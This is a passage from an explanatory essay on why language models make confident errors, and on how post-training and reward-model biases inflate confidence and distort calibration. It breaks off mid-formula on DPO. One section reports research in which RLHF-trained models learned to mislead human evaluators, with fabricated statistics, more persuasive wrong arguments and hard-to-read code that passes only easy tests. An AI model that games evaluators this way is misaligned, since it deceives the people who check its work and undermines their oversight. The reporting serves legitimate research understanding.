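In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically why a well-trained base model should make some errors, even if its training text contains none. They compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, which is in some sense easier.

Any base model can do the judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model labels a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in the text the model writes is at least

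2 × (share of statements it misjudges) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, roughly measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training distribution assign to the statements that the model labels valid. Pretraining should make δ small, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues give for calibration.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The ratio of valid responses to errors, V/E, is 2/364, or about 0.5%. A perfectly calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the statements must answer at least 19.5% of such questions with a wrong date.

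Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. The researchers use the share of training examples whose fact appears only once to estimate how many facts are missing from the data. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, the next fact is quite likely to be new.

Suppose a model trains on N = 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them concern a person whose birthday appears only once. With δ = 0, the theorem for facts of this kind gives

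error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N ≈ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

There is therefore at least a 99% chance that the model will give a wrong date for at least 18% of birthday questions. The paper's shorthand figure of 20% is accurate only for very large samples. With a million statements instead of 100 million, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate of about 20% in the larger example, so the bound is fairly tight.

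The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. A larger model can't recover an arbitrary fact that its training text never contained. More text could help, but only if it repeats enough of the one-off facts. If it mostly adds new people mentioned only once, the share of one-off facts may not fall.

Size helps with errors that come from a model being too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of old models that predicted each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the sentence is equally likely to start with "She" or "He", the model gets it wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid the error.

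The theory gives a minimum error rate for each model but not a guess rate, so it doesn't predict that confident errors rise with scale. It also assumes that users' questions cover the same subjects, in the same proportions, as the training text. Users who ask about more obscure subjects should see more errors.

The bound doesn't make errors unavoidable after post-training either. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. It would match its training text poorly, so δ would be large and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. In a separate argument, Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains after post-training to the way tests are graded.

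### Do larger models get worse within a long answer?

Most of these tests use short answers or lists. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested eleven models on long factual responses, in which an early mistake can affect what follows. Anthropic's Claude checked the individual claims, using web search for two of the three benchmarks. The study measured the share of claims that the evidence didn't support, whether or not the model had hedged them.

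The table shows results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of 401 prompts on many subjects. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. They are approximate because Chakrabarti estimated the starting rate and the relative rise with different statistical models.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported claims at the end | Rise in points |
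|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | ≈72% | ≈9 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | ≈57% | ≈19 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | ≈49% | ≈23 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | ≈42% | ≈20 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | ≈34% | ≈15 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | ≈28% | ≈17 |

The largest model deteriorates more over a response than the smallest, by about 17 points compared with 9, but it remains far more accurate throughout. By the end, about 28% of its claims are unsupported, less than half the smallest model's rate at the start.

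Chakrabarti concludes that reliability falls as models grow, but this conclusion depends heavily on measuring the rise as a ratio. A rise of 17 points more than doubles a starting rate of 11%, but would increase a rate of 63% by only about a quarter. In points, the rise peaks at 4 billion parameters and is slightly smaller at 32 billion than at 1.7 billion. The larger models lose more of their initial advantage than the ratio of starting rates would suggest, but not all of it.

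The advantage nearly disappeared on a harder set of questions about subjects from real chatbot conversations. The starting rate was 89.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 45.0% for the largest, but the calculated end rates were about 92% and 85%. This test covered only 48 subjects, and the 14-billion-parameter model deteriorated much less than the largest one, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

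Errors also tended to follow one another. In LongFact++ responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time after a supported claim and 80% after an unsupported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. The larger model was less likely to make an error in either case, but its error rate was 21 percentage points higher after an unsupported claim, compared with 6 points for the smallest model.

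This pattern alone doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because some parts of a subject may be harder than others. Chakrabarti therefore intervened while six models were writing, comparing each with a stronger model from the same family. Where the two differed sharply, the program reduced the chance of picking words on which they differed unusually. Unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74%. This suggests that word choices during writing cause many of the later errors, but the method isn't a practical fix because it needs a stronger model running alongside.

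On the biography prompts, two of the smallest Qwen3 model's 64 responses contained no checkable fact, compared with nine from the 14-billion-parameter model and seven from the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models may have declined to answer slightly more often, but these counts are small and a response without checkable facts isn't necessarily a refusal.

All eleven models are post-trained assistants, and Chakrabarti ran them with their reasoning modes off. The comparisons therefore show the effect of size within each company's post-training recipe, not the effect of larger-scale pretraining alone. The Pythia biographies come closer to isolating that effect, but the Pythia models are much older and have at most 12 billion parameters.

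## What does post-training do to confidence when scale is fixed?

Post-training usually makes a model more confident than its accuracy justifies. The effect appears in matched pairs of models from 4 to 70 billion parameters, so scale can't be the cause. The post-trained model therefore assigns a very high probability to more of its wrong answers. That doesn't by itself mean that users see more wrong answers, and post-training also teaches models to decline some questions.

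### GPT-4 and the temperature repair

The best-known case is GPT-4. When OpenAI released it in 2023, it compared the probability the model gave each option on a set of MMLU questions with how often that option was right. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model was much less well calibrated on the same questions. OpenAI has never released the base model, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

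A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem in assistants that Anthropic trained with RLHF, along with a cheap repair. They raised the temperature, a number T that divides the model's raw scores, called logits, before the scores become probabilities. For an option j with score zⱼ, the probability is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. If an assistant strongly favours option A on a multiple-choice question, for example, a higher temperature weakens that preference.

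| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| T = 2.5 | 56% | 18% | 14% | 12% |

If the assistant gets 56% of such questions right, the higher temperature has removed its overconfidence. Option A still has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the RLHF model's calibration on three tests. This suggests that RLHF had stretched the gaps between scores by a similar factor on all three, and that the model still had most of its information about which answers were doubtful. They called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

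The repair still works on newer assistants, at least for multiple-choice questions. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature on questions with known answers, which cut the expected calibration error from 10.8% to 1.5% for the Llama 3.1 8B assistant and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5 14B. When they used the base model as a guide instead of known answers, the errors were 2.9% and 2.4%, so a base model's calibration is good enough to correct the assistant built from it.

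None of this changes the most probable answer, so it helps software that reads the probabilities more than it helps people who read the text. It doesn't make the wording more cautious either. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) raised the temperature to its maximum, and the models still preferred phrases expressing certainty to those expressing doubt.

### High-probability errors in five matched pairs

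People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues instead tested open questions, with 12,509 from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying obscurity, and 9,758 from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The models always wrote their most probable answer, and a program checked it against a list of accepted names. As before, a wrong answer counts as a high-probability error if its average token probability is at least 0.95.

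The last column is calculated from the study's counts. It gives the share of wrong answers among all those that reached 0.95.

| Pair | Errors at 0.95 or above: base → post-trained | Ratio | ECE | Wrong share at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 4% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 16 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 3% → 26% |
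| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 10 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 20 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 4% → 23% |

The last column is probably more informative than the ratios of 10 to 35. A model that justifiably becomes more confident will give more answers above 0.95, and a few more of those will be wrong. But if it is well calibrated, no more than about 5% of the answers above 0.95 should be wrong. All five base models met that standard, and none of the assistants came close. The 5% is only a rough guide, because the average token probability isn't quite the probability that the answer is right.

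Between 84% and 95% of the five assistants' wrong answers still had an average probability below 0.95. A filter at that threshold would catch these errors, but it would also discard many correct answers.

Asking again is another common way to spot a guess, since a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. It worked badly on these errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers, at a temperature of 0.7, to questions that had produced high-probability errors. About 68% of the errors from Mistral 7B and 72% of those from Qwen3 8B persisted, and at most about 7% of the new samples were correct. Some persistence is inevitable because the researchers chose these answers for their high probability.

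### How much of the rise comes from the chat format?

Part of the rise comes from the chat template, which only the assistants received. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B and two other assistants with a plain question-and-answer prompt. The last column, again calculated from their counts, shows how much of the rise over the base model remained with this prompt.

| Pair | Base model | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat template | Share of the rise left |
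|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |

Even with the plain prompt, every assistant made at least four times as many high-probability errors as its base model, so the template can't be the whole cause. The researchers conclude that changed parameters account for most of the effect, but this fits Mistral best. For Llama 3 8B, most of the extra errors disappeared when the template was removed.

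The plain prompt may have removed too many errors because it left out the instruction and examples that the base model received. Without them, the assistants may have written longer answers, which tend to have a lower average probability.

If the template makes an assistant more certain, that is also part of the effect of post-training, not really an alternative explanation, because the assistant learned then how to respond to the template. People who use chatbots normally get the full effect.

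### Which step does the damage?

Huang and colleagues ran all 22,267 questions on the Llama 3.1 8B base model and on the three Tülu 3 checkpoints built from it, one for each step of post-training.

| Checkpoint | Errors at 0.95 or above | Added by this step | Share of total rise | Wrong share at 0.95 or above | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | – | – | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 195 | 25% | 8% | 2.82 |
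| After DPO | 621 | 363 | 46% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 231 | 29% | 13% | 1.94 |

All three steps increased the errors. DPO added the most in absolute terms, but SFT had the largest relative effect, multiplying the errors by 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR.

First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible first tokens of an answer. An entropy of 3.63 corresponds to a choice among about 38 equally likely tokens, and 1.94 to a choice among about 7. By this measure, SFT accounts for nearly half the narrowing and RLVR for about an eighth. The measure doesn't depend on answer length, which is useful because the answers got slightly longer, from about 2.5 tokens in the base model to just over 3 in the later checkpoints.

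Answer length caused more problems in the line of models from Mistral 7B through an SFT checkpoint to an assistant called Zephyr. At a threshold of 0.95, SFT seemed to cut high-probability errors from 186 to 13, and DPO then raised them to 655. But the SFT model had started to answer in sentences, whose ordinary words lower the average probability. At a threshold of 0.80, SFT raised the errors slightly, from 1,341 to 1,473.

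Huang and colleagues report that first-token entropy also fell sharply after SFT in the Zephyr line. They take this as proof that the model had become more certain of its answers, but many conversational answers start with a word such as "The", so a model can become very sure of its first token without becoming surer of the fact. Tülu 3's figures are more convincing because its answers contain little more than the name.

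SFT doesn't always harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3 4B, an assistant that had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained separate copies on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. SFT produced a well-calibrated model, with an ECE of 0.034. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence by improving accuracy, but according to the paper, it didn't fix the confidence itself.

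The training data may explain why SFT helped here and hurt in Tülu 3. For trivia and mathematics questions, the researchers trained the model on its own correct answers, and they added tasks in which it judged its answers. Examples from other sources can contain facts that the model hasn't learned, and imitating them teaches it to state unfamiliar facts confidently.

In theory, SFT should also harm calibration less than reinforcement learning does, because it minimises the same kind of penalty as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues use that penalty to explain why base models are calibrated. In their tests, instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke calibration.

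An earlier paper, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), compared the steps' effects on truthfulness. It post-trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B using about 100,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. It started with SFT on the preferred responses, then trained one version from that checkpoint with DPO and another with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF.

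Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after post-training, and SFT caused most of the drop. This measures wrong answers, not confidence, and the models were small and old even in 2024. A separate test does bear on confidence. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, on text the models wrote themselves. In Llama 7B, it fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after SFT, then to 5.72 with PPO or 5.94 with DPO. It also fell at both steps in the other three models.

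GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. RLHF improved it considerably, although OpenAI hadn't checked whether the RLHF data contained questions from the test. So post-training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful at the same time. Why preference training in particular raises confidence depends on which answers people prefer and reward models score highly.

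### Conflicting counts and falling accuracy

The five-pair study reports different error counts for what should be the same model, which makes its numbers less reliable. The Llama 3.1 8B base model makes 38 high-probability errors in the main comparison, 23 in a breakdown by benchmark and 63 in the comparison of checkpoints. The assistant makes 596 in the main comparison and 672 in the breakdown. Post-training therefore multiplies the errors by about 16 according to the main comparison, but by about 29 according to the breakdown.

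One appendix passage reports 1,615 high-probability errors for an "unaligned base model", but the label is probably wrong. The count is very close to the 1,630 errors that the Mistral assistant makes with its chat template, which suggests that it describes the assistant from which the researchers started their own training experiments. If it described the Mistral 7B base model instead, post-training would have had almost no effect on the number of these errors.

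These discrepancies don't change the direction of the effect. The lowest error count for the Llama assistant, 596, is still more than nine times the highest count for its base model, 63. The exact ratios are much less certain, so they are not a sound basis for ranking model families.

A more serious problem is that the study's accuracy results conflict. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training in every pair in the main comparison, but it rises in the breakdown by benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, the main comparison shows a fall from 55% to 46%, while the breakdown implies a rise from 39% to 51% on the same questions. The two sets of figures must come from different prompts or scoring rules, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

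Format and scoring could explain some of the fall in the main comparison. The scoring program strips phrases such as "Sure, the answer is" and looks for an accepted name. It may handle an assistant's varied style less well than the short answers of a base model with two examples to copy. The study also marks every answer right or wrong, with no separate category for abstention, so an assistant's "I don't know" would have counted as wrong.

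Two annotators checked 500 of the high-probability errors and confirmed 98.6% as real mistakes. This is good evidence for the error counts, at least for whichever set-up produced them. The audit doesn't settle the question about accuracy, because it excluded the many wrong answers with probabilities below 0.95.

If accuracy didn't really fall, the measured calibration errors are too high, but not by enough to remove the effect. If the Llama 3.1 8B assistant were actually as accurate as its base model, 9.7 points better than measured, and overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE would be about 0.262 − 0.097 = 0.165, still nine times the base model's 0.018.

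Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of models on MMLU, where single-letter answers leave little room for scoring mistakes. Accuracy rose after post-training in all six pairs, by an average of 3.7 points before they added the chat template. Calibration still got worse because confidence rose faster than accuracy, which shows that calibration can get worse without a loss of knowledge.

### What a user sees

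A base model might give a wrong answer, "Lyon", a probability of 0.60, while the assistant post-trained from it gives the same answer 0.97. Post-training has added one high-probability error, but a reader sees the same wrong answer from both models. The difference matters only when a program uses the probabilities, for example to withhold answers below some threshold.

Models seem less willing to abstain when they assign an answer high probability. In one test, Huang and colleagues instructed an assistant to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed only 5.6% of its high-probability errors, but also about a third of its correct answers.

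A user can also ask how sure the model is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the percentages GPT-4 and ChatGPT stated were substantially better calibrated than their token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. Some information about the models' uncertainty had therefore survived post-training, and users could get it by asking.

The open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested did much worse. With the chat template, the expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated percentages ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, while that of their token probabilities ranged from 0.11 to 0.42. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately, and the percentages didn't have to add up to 100. A model that gave every option 80% would have an ECE of 0.55, since only one option in four is right. Token probabilities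 can't fail this way, because a high probability for one letter leaves less for the others.

Comparing base models with assistants gives a clearer result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: as a stated percentage, as a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model assigned to the answer being true. The assistant with its chat template was worse calibrated than its base model in all 18 comparisons.

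### More confidence in an answer from the assistant's turn

The same study found that an assistant's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers showed each assistant a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. The same answer was part of the assistant's earlier reply in one version and part of the user's message in the other.

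| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in the assistant's version | Extra calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

Confidence was higher in the assistant's version for every model and method, though the gap varied a lot. When asked for a phrase, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in answers from its own turn, while Llama 3.1 70B was only 2.5 points more confident.

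The models seem to stick with answers that appear in the assistant's turn. This is surprising because assistants have a reputation for agreeing with users, which should make them more confident in an answer that the user proposes. The answers in the assistant's turn aren't necessarily the model's own. The researchers placed all four options there one after another, including options that the model wouldn't have chosen, so they measured confidence in an answer attributed to the model.

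This suggests that copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be right would give a better estimate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this improved calibration without retraining. It narrowed the gap between assistants and base models but didn't close it, so the bias is only part of what post-training does to confidence.

### Where in the model the certainty appears

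A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral 7B) and normally converts only the last layer's output into token probabilities. The logit lens is a technique that applies the same conversion to the outputs of earlier layers, showing which token would be most probable if the model stopped there.

Huang and colleagues looked layer by layer at answers that ended with a probability of at least 0.95. In Mistral 7B, the gap between the scores of the top two tokens stayed near zero through layer 26. Within a few more layers it passed 4, which makes the leading token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. The models also settled on their final token about 85% of the way through the layers or later.

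The analysis shows roughly where the certainty becomes visible, but not that post-training put it there. Any answer with a very high final probability must have a wide gap at the end, so the researchers had selected for the pattern they found. Correct answers and the base model's rare high-probability errors followed nearly the same path as the assistant's errors. The base model's errors settled at layer 27.9 on average, compared with 28.4 for the assistant's. The logit lens may also miss information that the middle layers hold in a form the final conversion can't decode.

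Another test in the study suggests that the models do hold such information. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell correct high-probability answers from wrong ones using only the model's internal activity. From the middle layers on, the classifiers' AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, both for the Mistral 7B base model and for a version with ten rounds of DPO training. Preference training had made the output more certain without erasing the internal difference between right and wrong answers. This agrees with the earlier temperature result, in which the uncertainty could also be recovered.

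Luo and colleagues come closer to isolating what post-training changes by comparing a base model and its assistant layer by layer on the same MMLU questions. When the two Llama 3.1 8B models chose the same option, their intermediate predictions were almost identical, but the assistant was more confident at the end. When they chose different options, their predictions diverged abruptly at an intermediate layer. Post-training therefore seems to inflate confidence in answers the base model would have given anyway, and to change the answer on other questions. The second effect is harder to undo with temperature scaling, because it never changes which option the model prefers.

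### Learning to say "I don't know"

However, post-training has also taught many assistants to admit ignorance, which base models rarely do. The assistants learned this from examples or rewards, as some did in the 2024 study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models.

This is compatible with the rise in high-probability errors. Suppose a base model spreads its probability over a dozen possible birthplaces for a person and gives "I don't know" 1%. Post-training tends to concentrate the probability on one response. If that response is "I don't know", the model abstains with high probability, and if it is the wrong town, the model makes a high-probability error. The effect on the guess rate depends on how often each happens, which a count of high-probability errors can't show.

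Research on models' internals has begun to explain what makes an assistant answer or decline a question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found signals inside Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model recognises from names it doesn't. Strengthening the signal for unknown names could make the assistant refuse questions about things it knew, while strengthening the signal for known names could make it invent details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

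They had found these signals with a tool trained on the base model, and the signals still controlled refusals in the assistant. So the ability to recognise an unfamiliar name seems to come from pretraining, while post-training links it to declining to answer. That would help explain why a larger or better-informed base model doesn't automatically abstain more, and why assistants with similar knowledge can guess at very different rates.

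Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the paper, the assistant declines to answer by default, and signals for a familiar name suppress the refusal. This can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name and gave the title of a well-known paper that he hadn't written.

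A mechanism like this should fail most often for names that appear in a model's training data but about which it has learned little. In the PopQA results of Huang and colleagues, high-probability errors were most common for subjects of middling popularity, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. This fits the idea, but a subject whose page gets 10 views a month is unlikely to be a familiar name, and questions about famous subjects produce fewer errors of every kind.

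## Why would training on human preferences reward confident errors?

People who compare chatbot responses tend to rate hedging and refusals lower, and they miss more factual errors when a text sounds confident. A model trained on their preferences can get higher reward by hedging less and attempting questions it should decline. This explains unhedged guesses fairly well, but it is a weaker explanation of why post-trained models give false answers such high probability. That may have more to do with the mathematics of training or with supervised fine-tuning.

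RLHF passes human judgement from annotators to a reward model and then to the language model. A preference for confidence can enter or grow at each step, even if nobody intends it.

### What annotators notice

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Most of the texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

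Annotators were right to penalise refusals in tasks such as summarising an article, which a model has little reason to refuse. If they judge factual questions the same way, a wrong answer is rated higher than "I don't know", and training on their choices should make the model guess more often. But they might penalise a model less for admitting that it doesn't know an obscure date.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more assertively or more cautiously. They carefully checked some of the outputs and compared their error counts with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. By the researchers' count, cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

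Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this is hard to interpret because good responses may sound more assertive. The errors that raters missed are better evidence of a bias toward assertiveness, although the researchers who set the standard for comparison knew what they were looking for.

*Relying on the Unreliable* examined four datasets of paired responses that developers had used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases that stress certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. Annotators therefore seem to prefer plain statements to both hedges and emphatic claims of certainty.

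Annotators' dislike of hedging may be partly justified. In the same study, when nine models were prompted to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, their hedged answers were right 32% of the time and their emphatic ones 53%. An annotator who rejects a hedged response may therefore often be rejecting a wrong one. The dataset comparison doesn't hold correctness fixed, so it can't separate a dislike of hedges from a dislike of errors.

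### What the reward model learns

A reward model gives each response a score r, and training minimises

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The difference between two responses' scores gives the predicted probability that people will prefer one to the other. A difference of 0 means 50%, and a difference of 2 means about 88%.

*Relying on the Unreliable* tested the public reward model on questions about capital cities. The responses contained only an opening, such as "I think it's", so there was no right or wrong answer to score. In a separate test, 25 people saw similar openings and said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

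| Opening | Example | Average reward | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's…" | 4.03 | Nearly 90% |
| Emphatic | "I'm 100% certain it's…" | 0.82 | Nearly 90% |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's…" | −1.86 | About 10% |

The reward model scores plain openings 5.89 points higher than hedged ones. If the scores have their usual meaning, this gap corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that a person would prefer the plain opening. In the datasets used to train the reward model, annotators chose plain texts over hedged ones only about 9% more often. Training may therefore have turned a slight human preference into a near-certainty. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because real responses differ in many ways besides hedging, while the test scored hedging alone.

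The last column of the table shows that people trusted a plain answer as much as an emphatic one. A preference for plain statements therefore matters, because people can believe a model's answer without added emphasis.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested stated confidence instead of wording. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test of reward models, and added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Because the scores were random, they contained no information about quality. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher one, even if the benchmark marked that response as the worse of its pair. When the worse response in a pair had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models chose the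 worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

Because the responses were identical, this is cleaner evidence of a bias than the dataset comparison. The source of the bias is less clear. Datasets of human preferences rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn the bias from people choosing between a "3" and a "9". They may have extended a preference for assured wording to numbers.

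### From scores to wording

As in emulated fine-tuning, the best solution in RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each response by an exponential factor:

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a model opens half its answers with a hedge and half without, and that the rewards differ by 5.89, as above. With β = 2, the odds of a plain opening rise by a factor of exp(5.89/2) ≈ 19, so the model hedges in about 5% of its answers after training. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. If refusals also score badly, training moves probability from "I don't know" to a specific answer in the same way.

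However, this doesn't make the model more certain of any particular fact. Suppose it gives two towns similar probabilities, and the reward model can't distinguish the correct one. Training then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The model will write "It's Lyon" instead of "It may be Lyon", but it is as likely as before to name the other town.

A model's wording can fail to reflect the probability it assigns to its answer. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), the estimated assertiveness of a model's explanations correlated at only 0.064 with its internal certainty. The assertiveness estimates were reasonable, correlating at 0.55 with people's ratings. A bias towards assured wording is therefore a good explanation of unhedged errors, but it does not fully explain the high-probability errors in matched pairs.

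Leng and colleagues also found that models mostly stated confidence at the top of the scale after preference training, but used a wider range before it. They report that reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model made calibration worse than after SFT, but their detailed results for Llama 3 8B mostly show the opposite. Across six tests and two ways of prompting, expected calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons.

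Higher accuracy explains much of that fall. On grade-school mathematics problems with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have stayed close to 100%, and its calibration improved because it got more answers right.

A variant of the experiment fits the theory better. Ordinary training prompts don't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores has little opportunity to affect training. When Leng and colleagues added requests for a score to a quarter of the simpler training prompts and kept the same reward model, the calibration error was higher than after ordinary training in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, with direct answers, it was 0.55 instead of 0.43. The bias seems to do the most harm when training lets the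 model exploit it. Training with reward models corrected for this bias produced better-calibrated assistants.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the whole chain on people. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another of the same size to write programs. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge its output from before and after this training.

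The question-answering experiment used two reward models. A general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models, and a task-specific one learned from human judgements of answers and arguments. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two people's judgements.

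The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
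| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result there isn't caused by the model failing on different problems.

The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

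The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and passed the few tests people tried. One of its wrong programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but people could see the mistake in its clearer code. Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs written after training, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests.

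The researchers then repeated the training with a reward for correctness alone. They rewarded a question-answering model only for choosing the right option, and a programming model only for passing all the tests. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training with the flawed rewards.

This points to flaws in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself. The programming comparison is more convincing because the main difference is whether a program has to pass two easy tests or all the tests. In the question-answering control, the reward ignored the argument, so training did not push the model to make it persuasive. Many evaluators found the arguments weak and chose "not sure", which the study counts as not accepting the answer.

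Wen and colleagues show that wrong answers can become harder to spot. They don't show that a model answers more questions it should decline, because their models always had to choose an option or write a program. The finding is still relevant to confident errors because the harm comes from errors that readers don't notice.

### Why DPO keeps pushing

DPO has no separate reward model, but Huang and colleagues argue that its formula still drives up confidence. They start from a pair of responses, with y_w the preferred one and y_l the rejected one. The model being trained assigns them probabilities π(y_w) and π(y_l), and a frozen copy from before DPO assigns them π_ref(y_w) and π_ref(y_l). The margin between the responses is

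Δ = ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

It starts at zero and grows when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO minimises

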